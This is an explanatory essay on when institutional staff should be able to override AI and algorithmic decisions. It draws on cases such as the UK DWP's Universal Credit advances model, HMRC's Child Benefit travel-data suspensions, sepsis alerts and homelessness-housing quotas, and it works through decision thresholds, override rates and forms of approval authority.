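# When staff should be able to override an AI built into an institution's work

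## Where AI sits in institutional decisions and what an override is

Benefits offices, employers, hospitals and customer service centres use AI systems in decisions about people, such as whether to pay a claim, invite an applicant to interview, renew a prescription or answer an enquiry. The systems range from statistical models that score each case to chatbots built on large language models. Some advise an employee, who then decides. Others act on their own, and an employee sees a case only if something brings it to their attention. Either way, the institution has to decide when staff may override the system. An override is a staff member's decision to act against the system's output in a particular case.

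### Decision aids and gatekeepers

A decision aid gives staff a score, warning or recommendation, but the case stays undecided until a person makes the decision. A gatekeeper's output takes effect, or stops a case from reaching staff, unless someone intervenes. An institution can tell which kind of system it has by checking what happens to a case when nobody acts.

Benefits agencies use or plan to use AI both as a decision aid and as a gatekeeper. Michigan uses a decision aid named MiCARA to check applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food aid scheme, for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a case. Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the state holds an eligibility specialist responsible for every decision. Australia's disability insurance scheme, the NDIS, has planned something closer to a gatekeeper. Guardian Australia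 reported in December 2025, citing an internal briefing, that a computer program would generate participants' support plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The agency states in *a new way of planning* that trained staff will always approve plans. Both accounts can be true, because staff may be allowed to approve a plan but not to change it, in which case they have no override.

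In hiring, a suitability score beside each application is a decision aid if a recruiter reads all the applications. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes a more typical automated route, in which candidates go through CV screening, tests and recorded video interviews with no human on the other end. Software that rejects candidates along that route is a gatekeeper.

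A healthcare system can start as a decision aid and later make decisions itself. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI service that renews existing prescriptions. During the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, so the service is a decision aid. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the later steps. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it. From request 251 in each group, the system makes the decision, and a physician who disagrees is correcting a renewal it has already sent.

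Customer service systems may answer questions from staff or from the public. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* announces a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about food aid policy in a specific case, leaving the caseworker to decide what to tell the claimant. Some US states use chatbots to answer beneficiaries' questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, as Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and staff will then have no case in which to override the chatbot.

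An institution's own label for its AI system is weak evidence of whether the system supports decisions or makes them. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), drew on evidence from over 30 employers and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Key findings* adds that some employers may wrongly class a tool as decision support when it could be making the decisions. The employers volunteered their evidence and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding shows that an employer can make this mistake in good faith, but not how common the mistake is.

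### One claim, from data entry to appeal

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes enough about one of its machine learning models to show how a claim moves through it. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover costs before their first payment. The model rates these requests for fraud risk before payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. The sequence below follows DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

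1. Data entry. The claimant supplies her details, and the live claim data pass to the model. A person can intervene here by correcting a wrong entry.
2. Model output. The model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent, and a request above a set threshold counts as high risk. Nobody weighs the individual case at this point, though managers can move the threshold, retrain the model or withdraw it.
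3. Staff screen. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, mixed with a control group of randomly sampled ones. The employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that a model generated the referral. She can look at all the available and relevant information.
4. Decision. The employee approves or declines the advance. Any override happens here.
5. Appeal. The claimant can appeal against the decision in the ordinary way. She can also simply make another request.

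DWP calls the human decision in step four the "ultimate safeguard" and states that the model makes no automated decisions. That is accurate for requests that reach an employee, but the same record reports a median payment delay of one day for these requests compared with those "approved automatically". This means no employee needs to look at a request below the threshold unless another of the department's fraud controls picks it out. The model is therefore a decision aid for the cases it flags and close to a gatekeeper for those it lets through.

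DWP's model is also an unusual decision aid because it selects the employee's cases but does not show her a score. If she approves a request the model flagged, an analyst could later count that as an override, even though she did not know she was contradicting the model. DWP chose this arrangement to guard against human bias. It also uses the random cases as a baseline, and calculates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk.

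Lilian Greenwood, answering for DWP in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), told MPs that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A referral under the advances model is different because it leads to a decision about payment, though a claimant waiting for that decision may not notice the difference. DWP is now testing another model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, and staff again make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

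### What does not count as an override

People intervene in these systems in several ways, and an institution that counts them all as overrides will misread its own records.

Correcting an input is the action most easily confused with an override. Michigan uses character recognition software to read documents such as pay stubs into its food aid system, and staff then verify the entries (States Newsroom, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Suppose the software reads a monthly wage of $1,200 as $2,100. An employee who corrects the figure, runs the check again and accepts the new result has not overridden anything. In an override, the employee leaves the inputs as they are and departs from the output, perhaps because she knows something that the form has no field for. An office whose staff spend all day correcting bad data could show almost no overrides,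 and its managers might wrongly conclude that the system needs little human attention.

An appeal comes after the decision, and the person affected has to start it. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, told States Newsroom that under an earlier Michigan unemployment system, people could get a human to review their case only by appealing and appearing before a judge. That leaves finding the error to someone who may have no lawyer, no computer and a short deadline. An override can spare them the appeal, because staff can correct a wrong decision before it reaches them.

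Switching a system off or retraining it changes how it treats everyone. The DWP fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged different groups for staff review with how often staff then refused payment. Non-UK nationals were more likely than UK nationals to be flagged but no more likely to be refused an advance afterwards, and some age groups showed a similar mismatch. The department kept the model running and decided to retrain it. An employee who approves one wrongly flagged request helps that claimant but doesn't change how the model flags others.

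An override also needs somebody with the power to make it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override her hospital's AI scheduling system. She is a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences, and her story illustrates how a hospital can employ plenty of people who work with a system without giving any of them authority over its output.

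### Overrides have a direction

Staff can override the system by granting something it would refuse or by refusing something it would grant. Wrongly granting and wrongly refusing affect different people, and institutions often count only some of these mistakes.

In SNAP, the programme's main measure pushes staff towards refusing applicants, even if nobody orders them to. This measure, the payment error rate, covers overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with an error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs themselves. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, and Blake cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to contribute on that year's figures. A caseworker who overrides a warning on an application and wrongly pays raises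 her state's error rate, but if she refuses an eligible family, the rate does not change and the family goes without grocery money.

A wrong grant can also harm the claimant. DWP points out that stopping an incorrect advance spares the claimant from having to repay the debt. The harm from a wrong refusal depends on how easily the person can try again. A claimant who is declined an advance can submit a new request, but the money she asked for was to live on.

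Where a service is scarce, an override in one person's favour can leave less for someone else. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies homelessness services, where a caseworker can move a household from emergency shelter, the default, to transitional housing, which has fewer places. The paper models the caseworker as having a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. She should use one only if the gain to the current household is at least as large as the expected value of keeping that override for later. With two periods and one override left, that value is the average gain she can expect from having the override available in the last period. It may therefore be worth withholding an override that would help today's household, because a household that needs it more could arrive later.

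Administrative data from St. Louis are consistent with part of this account. When residents had recently left one type of housing and freed places, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. But the researchers had to infer the default rule from past assignments using decision trees, so an override here means an assignment that differed from the reconstructed rule, not a caseworker's rejection of advice seen on a screen.

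### Two ways to fail

Staff can go wrong by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. Researchers who study how people use AI advice call the first over-reliance and the second under-reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the system is right and whether the employee accepts its output.

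| | Staff accept the output | Staff override the output |
|---|---|---|
| System right | A: correct output stands | B: mistaken override |
| System wrong | C: error passes through | D: corrective override |

The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that staff override, or (B + D) / (A + B + C + D). A corrective override is an override of a wrong output (cell D). In a yes-or-no decision, a corrective override produces the right answer, but if the output is an amount, such as weekly hours of home care, staff may correctly reject the system's figure and still choose a wrong one.

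The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well staff are doing. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100, a rate of 10 percent. In the first office, 80 of the overrides correct an error. Twenty errors go uncorrected and staff add 20 of their own, which leaves 40 wrong decisions. In the second office, only 10 overrides correct an error, about what staff would achieve by choosing cases at random. Ninety errors go uncorrected and staff add another 90, which leaves 180 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they had accepted every recommendation.

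An override rate depends on which cases are counted. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the physicians acted on every disagreement, they overrode 9 percent of the recommendations. TechTarget reported that the system passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician. If those cases are included, the override rate falls to about 6.5 percent. Neither rate shows whether the physician or the system was right when they disagreed.

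The hard part of filling in the table is establishing whether the output was right without simply taking the employee's word for it. DWP's fairness assessment treats a referral as correct when the employee goes on to refuse payment. That definition always counts the employee's decision as correct, so cells B and C are empty however many mistakes staff make. In Michigan, MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews within three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, but Blake reports that officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case incorrectly.

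Laboratory researchers can use questions with known answers and record what people think before they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme that uses this information to distinguish people who abandon a correct answer for wrong advice from people who never had the correct answer. Workplace records rarely include that first opinion. Having it lets researchers measure separately how often people miss useful help and how often the AI misleads them, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did with teams answering questions alongside AI systems. The teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to gain from the AI's help, and the AI misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10 percent when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. The percentages do not carry over to a benefits office, because the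 teams were answering questions rather than working through a queue of cases. But both failures occurred in the same teams, which a single rate would have hidden.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It explains only some of the cases in cell C. An employee who approves a forged payslip that nobody could have spotted lets an error through, but not because of automation bias. The term does apply if the real payslip was in the file and she relied on the system's figure anyway. To tell these cases apart, an institution has to know what the employee could see when she decided, as well as what she decided.

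## When an override improves the decision

An employee looking at a system's output rarely knows for certain whether it is right, so she has to work with probabilities. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, given everything she knows about the case. If she overrides a wrong output, she avoids the loss it would have caused. If she overrides a right one, she causes a loss that would not otherwise have occurred. She should override when

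p × loss avoided > (1 − p) × loss caused

If wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it would do equal damage, a staff member should override whenever the output is more likely to be wrong than right. If wrongly stopping a payment does four times as much damage as wrongly continuing it, she should override a stop once the probability that the stop is wrong passes 0.2.

Deciding whether to override an output that may be wrong is like deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. In the 1970s, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed a method for calculating the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the reasoning. Treatment brings a net benefit B if the patient has the disease and a net harm H if she does not. If P is the probability that she has it, the doctor breaks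 even when P × B = (1 − P) × H, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + B/H). For an override, P is the probability that the output is wrong, B is the loss avoided by overriding a wrong output, and H is the loss caused by overriding a correct one.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the losses. A caseworker makes a version of this mistake if she knows a family would go hungry without the money and therefore judges the decision to stop payment more likely to be wrong. The hardship increases the loss from a wrongful stop, but it isn't evidence that the family is eligible.

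The two physicians' later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of ordering a test before deciding, with one threshold for testing and another for treating without a test. Benefits staff can also gather more information before deciding. If a phone call could settle whether a claimant has moved abroad, the caseworker should usually call before accepting or overriding the stop.

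According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, clinicians have not widely used the threshold model, because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones doctors act on. A caseworker with a queue won't do the calculation for every file either. The rule is more useful to the people who write her guidance, because they have to decide which signs indicate that an output is likely to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is.

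### Why average accuracy does not settle a case

Suppose a system stops 1,000 benefit payments and 900 of the stops are right. Before a caseworker opens a file, the probability p that the stop is wrong is 0.1. She then notices a sign that is not available to the system and that appears in 60 percent of wrong stops and 5 percent of right ones. The sign is therefore present in 60 wrong stops and 45 right ones, so p for these cases is 60/105, or 0.57. If she overrides all 105, she corrects 60 wrong decisions and reverses 45 right ones, and the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 915.

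The result changes if the sign is also common among right stops.

| | Sign appears in 5% of right stops | Sign appears in 20% of right stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stops with the sign | 60 | 60 |
| Right stops with the sign | 45 | 180 |
| p when the sign is present | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Correct decisions if staff override every case with the sign | 915 | 780 |
| Overriding pays if a wrongful stop costs more than | 0.75 times a wrongful payment | 3 times a wrongful payment |

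The system is 90 percent accurate in both columns, but that figure describes all 1,000 stops, and the caseworker is deciding about the smaller group that shares the sign. Overall accuracy still determines how strong the sign must be. Right stops outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so a stop with the sign is more likely wrong than right only if the sign is more than nine times as common among wrong stops as among right ones. The sign in the first column is 12 times as common among wrong stops, and the one in the second column only three times. Staff need stronger evidence to override a more accurate system. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, the sign would have to be more than 99 times as common.

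Staff also need relevant information that the system lacks. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) considers people who look identical in the available data. The prediction with the best average score for such a group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in it and how the evaluator scores mistakes. An employee who weighs the same data differently can at best match a well-built, up-to-date system. To beat it, she needs a fact that distinguishes some members of the group from the rest, so that she can treat them differently.

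Such facts are private information, meaning relevant facts that the member of staff has and the system does not, even if they are held in another of the institution's own databases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large US city who received an algorithm's risk assessment for each defendant. It likewise separates the characteristics available to both judge and algorithm from those available only to the judge.

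Some psychologists have objected to applying group rates to individuals. Recht quotes Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that a particular delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, whatever proportion of similar delinquents reoffend. Each decision to stop a benefit is likewise either right or wrong, but the caseworker doesn't know which, and her experience of earlier claimants is itself a set of past cases. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, doctors' clinical experience would be as useless as statistics.

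### What one more fact did in Child Benefit

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped thousands of real payments in 2025 after matching Child Benefit claims against airline travel records to find parents who had moved abroad. Staff had to decide whether to act on the match, as they would with an AI system's output, although the match was not an AI system.

HMRC knew that travel records could not establish where someone lived, because they included, for example, people who had booked a flight and then cancelled. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a 2024 pilot in which experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that claimants still had jobs in the UK. They dropped 12 percent of the matches on that evidence. For the first full rollout, temporary staff replaced the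 experienced ones. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after staff had suspended the payments.

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told MPs in a letter that about 23,700 of these cases had closed by late July and that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible. So p, the probability that a claimant was eligible, was about 0.61 before anyone looked at an individual file. At that probability, suspending payment immediately makes sense only if a wrongful payment does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful suspension.

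Knowing that a claimant lived in Northern Ireland would have raised p further, to 0.90. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 of them were eligible. People living there could fly abroad, return through Ireland and cross the land border without creating a record of their return. Only about 5 percent of the wrongly suspended claimants lived in Northern Ireland, so staff would have caught few of the errors this way.

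Payroll records, which HMRC had held all along, covered far more of the errors. When HMRC brought back a simplified check in the autumn, it restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, more than a third of the number it eventually found eligible.

These figures depend on how HMRC decided who was eligible. It began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 14,400 may therefore have moved abroad after all. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. Claimants across the UK could use the telephone route, though, so it doesn't explain why those in Northern Ireland were so much more likely to be eligible.

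### Ranking the grounds for an override

Staff give many reasons for overriding an AI, and these range in strength from ones that remove the basis for its output to ones that may have nothing to do with whether the output is wrong.

1. A wrong or outdated input. The output describes somebody else's circumstances, or circumstances that have changed. HMRC's match, for instance, included travel records that belonged to other people. A false record removes the reason for the stop, although the claimant could still be ineligible for some other reason. Staff should correct the input and run the system again if they can, and override only if they can't.

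2. Conflict with a legal rule. The system can be right about the facts and the decision still be wrong. Some people who live abroad remain entitled to Child Benefit, including crown servants posted overseas and some claimants who move to countries that have a social security agreement with the UK. Once staff have confirmed that an exception applies, better travel data would make no difference.

3. A decisive fact the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book comparing clinical judgement with statistical prediction. As Recht retells it, a statistical table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance near zero. The fact is decisive because people with newly broken legs hardly ever go to the cinema, however regular their habits were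 before. Current UK wages can play a similar part in a residence case, but they are less decisive. HMRC's experienced staff had to allow for gaps in pay, occupational pensions and employers that operate internationally.

4. A case unlike those the system learned from. This shows that the system's accuracy figure may not apply, but not that the output is wrong. HMRC's pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months. The rollout covered five years, and HMRC noticed the change only after it had begun. The longer period made it more likely that the match would pick out a parent whose child was born after the absence. Populations also change while a system stays the same, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can remain in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. In an unfamiliar case, staff should set the output aside as evidence and decide from the file.

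5. An unexplained hunch. The employee thinks the output is wrong but cannot point to a fact. How much this shows depends on how often her earlier hunches were right, and usually nobody has counted.

6. A different view of the goal. The employee accepts the system's account of the case but thinks the institution is too strict or too lenient. This is not evidence of an error, so it leaves p where it was.

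An employee may have several of these grounds at once, and a weak one can lead her to a strong one. If a claim feels wrong and she then finds a payslip that explains why, her ground for overriding is the payslip.

### Whether experts' hunches carry information

Experienced staff often object to ranking hunches low. They say they notice when something is off about a case before they can explain it, and that this knowledge is lost if they must state a fact to justify an override.

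Angelova and colleagues found support for this among some judges. They built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the information that both the judges and the original algorithm had. The most skilled judges, about one in ten, did better than this second algorithm, so their departures from its predictions contained something useful. The less skilled judges did worse than it, which suggests that their departures were mostly noise.

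College advisers seem to have used private information too. At Georgia State University, an algorithm flagged students at academic risk, and advisers chose how to help each student. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether, among students who looked alike in the data an algorithm could use, the advisers' choices were still associated with how the students later did. The researchers found such a link for five kinds of intervention and estimated that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". They point out that the test can't prove expertise. A link could also appear if advisers picked students at random and the help worked.

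Meehl replied to such evidence that when a clinician says a patient is an exception, someone should check how often she has been right about exceptions before. Experts have a poor record against formulas on straightforward predictions. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons between expert judgement and mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was clearly better in 46 percent, the two were about equal in 48 percent, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. This evidence applies most directly to experts who use the same information as the formula, and less to a caseworker who has just spoken to the claimant.

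People also see reasons to override where there are none. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other defendants whose measured risk was low. The earlier arrest was almost no evidence about these defendants, but it probably felt like a warning.

Managers can be right not to let experts override the system on a hunch alone, even when the experts are right that their hunches mean something. In the worked example, suppose a caseworker senses that something is wrong in 60 percent of wrong stops and 20 percent of right ones. Her hunch is informative, because it is three times as common when the system has made a mistake. Yet if she overrides the system whenever she has it, correct decisions fall from 900 to 780.

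A better use for the hunch is to choose which files to check. The caseworker would look more closely at 240 cases and find an error in one out of four, compared with one out of ten if she picked stops at random. In both studies, the private information that seemed to help was mostly information that people could name. Advisers' notes mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances, which students had told them about in meetings. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Survey answers are only suggestive evidence of how people decide, but they give an institution a reason to ask staff for the fact behind a hunch and to allow them time to find it.

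### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about aims

Two caseworkers can agree that a stop has a 25 percent chance of being wrong and still disagree about whether to override it. A caseworker who thinks a wrongful stop is five times as bad as a wrongful payment will override, while one who thinks it is twice as bad will let the stop stand. More evidence about the claimant's residence would not settle this, because they disagree about how bad each error is.

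Angelova and colleagues separated the two kinds of disagreement by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 70 percent it rated least risky. A judge who overrides only because she prefers to release more people will do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison. One who does better is recognising risks that the algorithm misses. A benefits office whose system gives a score could do something similar. If a caseworker restored 100 payments, the office could check whether she found more errors than there were among the 100 stops the system was least sure of.

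How much room staff have to apply their own aims depends on the decision. The bail judges had very little, since the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. In medicine, the patient's own priorities can legitimately change the decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment, and doubling that weight doubles the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A benefit decision is harder because a wrongful stop harms the claimant, while a wrongful payment costs the public money. If each caseworker chooses her own balance between them, identical claimants can get different results from different caseworkers. The institution should therefore set the balance, and a caseworker who thinks it is wrong should argue for changing it for everyone.

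Staff can still consider facts about a particular claimant's losses. A caseworker may learn that a parent has no savings and cannot pay the rent if the money stops. Wrongly stopping the money would then cause an unusually large loss, so staff can override at a lower p while still applying the institution's own priorities.

HMRC did not set the balance clearly before its rollout. It described the effect on eligible claimants in its equality assessment as a small administrative burden, although it planned to suspend their payments while they proved they were eligible. An internal audit later found that HMRC had not properly considered how much risk it was willing to accept, and the National Audit Office recommended that it specify this so that staff could apply it consistently.

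When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it restored the payroll check at the start and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Marks reported that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants, so the match was still wrong about as often as it was right. But eligible parents who replied in time no longer lost payments while HMRC checked.

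## Who may override, and within what limits

A caseworker with good grounds for an override still needs the authority to make it. Institutions' rules range from leaving the decision to her alone to prohibiting overrides altogether. Limits on overrides can stop staff from reversing a correct output, but none of them ensures that anyone will notice an error.

| Form of authority | Cost in staff time | Errors it can stop | Errors it lets through |
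|---|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | Only the time to decide | System errors that staff spot | Mistaken overrides of every kind |
| Required reason | A minute or so per override | Overrides that staff cannot explain | Mistaken overrides with a plausible reason; system errors that staff sense but cannot explain |
| Approval by a supervisor or committee | The approver's time, plus the wait | Mistaken overrides that the approver recognises | System errors that staff do not think worth a request |
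| Second reviewer | A second reading of the file | One person's slips and misjudgements | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Monetary limit | None below the limit, approval time above it | Large mistaken payments | Small mistaken payments |
| Quota | Time spent choosing which cases deserve an override | Overrides that gain little | System errors that staff find after using up the quota |
| No override | None until somebody appeals | All mistaken overrides | All system errors, until somebody appeals |

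### Free discretion and required reasons

Free discretion suits staff who often have information the system lacks. In the benefits example above, acting on a sign of error raised correct decisions from 900 to 915 out of 1,000 when the sign was rare among correct stops, but cut them to 780 when it was common. An office that grants free discretion therefore depends on its staff choosing good signs of error.

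Requiring staff to give a reason for an override takes little time, and it excludes overrides based on an unexplained hunch, including some that would have been right. The requirement does little if a busy employee can pick the first reason from a menu on the form.

### Asking for approval

Suppose the caseworker must ask a supervisor before overriding. She brings all 105 stops that have the sign, of which 60 are wrong and 45 are right. The supervisor approves overriding 54 of the wrong stops and 15 of the right ones, so the office ends up with 939 correct decisions. At ten minutes each, the requests take the supervisor 17.5 hours.

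The benefit disappears if having to ask discourages the caseworker. If she brings only a third of the cases, 20 wrong stops and 15 right ones, the same supervisor approves overrides for 18 of the wrong stops and 5 of the right ones. The total is then 913, slightly worse than when she decided alone.

In 2023, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described needing a physician's approval to override an AI alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal. The alert flagged a patient as having sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but she was sure that the algorithm had not allowed for his leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was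 wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test came back negative.

The hospital replied that it recommends the protocol but does not require it. It said that a nurse who feels strongly that an alert makes no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees with the alert should speak to a physician, but the accounts differ on whether she needs permission or only advice. If nurses believe they need permission, the hospital has an approval rule in practice, even if its policy does not require approval.

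The negative test shows that the alert was wrong about this patient, but not that Beebe should have skipped the test. If missing a case of sepsis were 50 times as bad as drawing blood unnecessarily, a nurse should skip the test only when she is more than 98 percent sure that the alert is wrong. Beebe may have been that sure. A hospital can still reasonably want a physician to confirm the nurse's judgment, provided that a physician is available.

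The American Medical Association gives figures for a different sepsis tool, TREWS, that suggest how many requests an approval rule could generate. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced alerts on nearly 32,000 cases. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90 percent of these and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those they evaluated, leaving roughly 18,000 unconfirmed. A ten-minute approval call for each unconfirmed case would have taken about 3,000 hours in total, with around five calls per hospital per day.

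Getting approval for an override can take longer than a phone call. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the magazine of the union National Nurses United, reports that E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts. He said he had to call the attending physician, and both of them then wrote a report. Nurses whose managers time their work have a further reason not to ask for approval. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports that Kaiser's call centre nurses complained that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety.

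### A second reviewer

A supervisor who approves overrides usually hears the employee's argument and decides whether it is good enough. A second reviewer reads the file and reaches her own view, ideally before she learns what the employee concluded. This takes longer but gives her a better chance of finding something the employee missed. If both rely on the same misleading document, though, they will probably make the same mistake.

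The second reviewer can catch errors only in the files she is given. In the benefits example, the caseworker overrides 105 stops and leaves 895 in place, 40 of them wrongly. A reviewer who sees only the overrides cannot help any of those 40 claimants. To find them, she would also have to read the other 895 files, or about 22 for each wrong stop. An office that cannot review them all could still have her read a random sample, which would at least show roughly how many errors staff are accepting.

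### Refund and waiver limits

A company might let a customer service agent override an AI system's refusal and pay a refund of up to $50, while a supervisor decides on larger refunds. A similar limit can apply to the fees an agent may waive. A monetary limit caps the damage from any single mistaken override. But it doesn't depend on how likely the refusal is to be wrong, so an agent with clear proof that the company owes a customer $400 still has to ask a supervisor.

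The company can set the limit by comparing the cost of approval with the money it saves. Suppose each request takes $10 of staff time, one in five of the refunds agents want to pay is mistaken, and supervisors catch half of the mistaken ones. Approval then saves a tenth of the refund on average, so it saves more than it costs only on refunds above $100. The break-even point is higher if supervisors also block some refunds that customers are owed, or if customers leave while they wait.

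A limit on each refund does not cap the total. Two hundred mistaken refunds of $40 cost as much as 20 of $400, and an agent can avoid the limit by splitting a large refund in two. She may also offer $50 to a customer who is owed $60, because that spares them both the wait. To notice either habit, the company would have to look at each agent's total and at how many payments fall exactly on the limit.

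Monetary limits also work in only one direction. They restrict what an agent can give away but not what she can refuse.

### One override, two cases

A quota limits how many times an employee may override. Pokharel and colleagues work out the best way to use one. In each of T periods in their model, two households compete for one housing place. The default gives the place to the needier household, while an override gives it to the household that would benefit more. The gain from overriding is the difference between the two households' benefits, or zero if the needier household would also benefit more. The caseworker starts with K overrides and sees the gain in each period before she decides. With k overrides left, she should use one when

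gain now ≥ (value of the remaining periods with k overrides) − (their value with k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of saving the override for later. It is lower when she has more overrides left and zero in the last period, because she can't use the override after that.

Take the case of one override and two periods. In each period the gain is 0 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and 10 with probability 1/4. If the caseworker saves her override for the second period, she can expect a gain of

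1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 10 = 3

She should therefore pass up a first gain of 2 and take a first gain of 10. A quarter of the time she gains 10 immediately, and the rest of the time she waits and can expect 3. Her total expected gain is

1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 3 = 4.75

Without a quota, she could expect a gain of 3 in each period, or 6 in total. If she used her override on the first gain of any size, she could expect 4.5, so waiting for a larger gain recovers only a little of what she loses under the quota. The quota also treats identical households differently. One that stands to gain 2 is turned down if it arrives first, but it gets the place if it arrives second and the override is still unused.

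These choices depend on how unequal the gains are, but not on their overall scale. Multiplying every gain by 100 would also make waiting 100 times more valuable, so the choices would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, across a broad class of distributions. But if the possible gains were 0, 5 and 7, with the same probabilities as before, the caseworker should take either positive gain as soon as it appears, even though the expected later gain would still be 3. Saving overrides makes most sense where a few cases matter far more than the rest, and the paper suggests studying intensive care triage.

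A quota can never improve outcomes in this model, because the caseworker sees every gain correctly and never makes a mistaken override. Managers usually impose quotas because they fear mistaken overrides, but a quota helps with those only if staff can tell their strong cases from their weak ones. If the benefits caseworker could override only 50 of her 105 stops and picked them at random, she would end up with about 907 correct decisions, compared with 915 without a quota. Quotas are easier to defend where each override uses up something scarce, such as a housing place.

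The St. Louis homelessness records that the paper analyses come from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers relied on professional judgement and had no AI recommendation to override. The researchers reconstructed a default using a small decision tree trained on 34 facts about each household. They then compared caseworkers' departures from that default with the number of people who had left each type of housing in the previous week. When exits from transitional housing were one standard deviation higher (4.4 more exits), the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter even though the tree predicted transitional housing were 19 percent lower. The odds that they would choose transitional housing even though the tree predicted a shelter were 10 percent higher, but the evidence for that was weaker.

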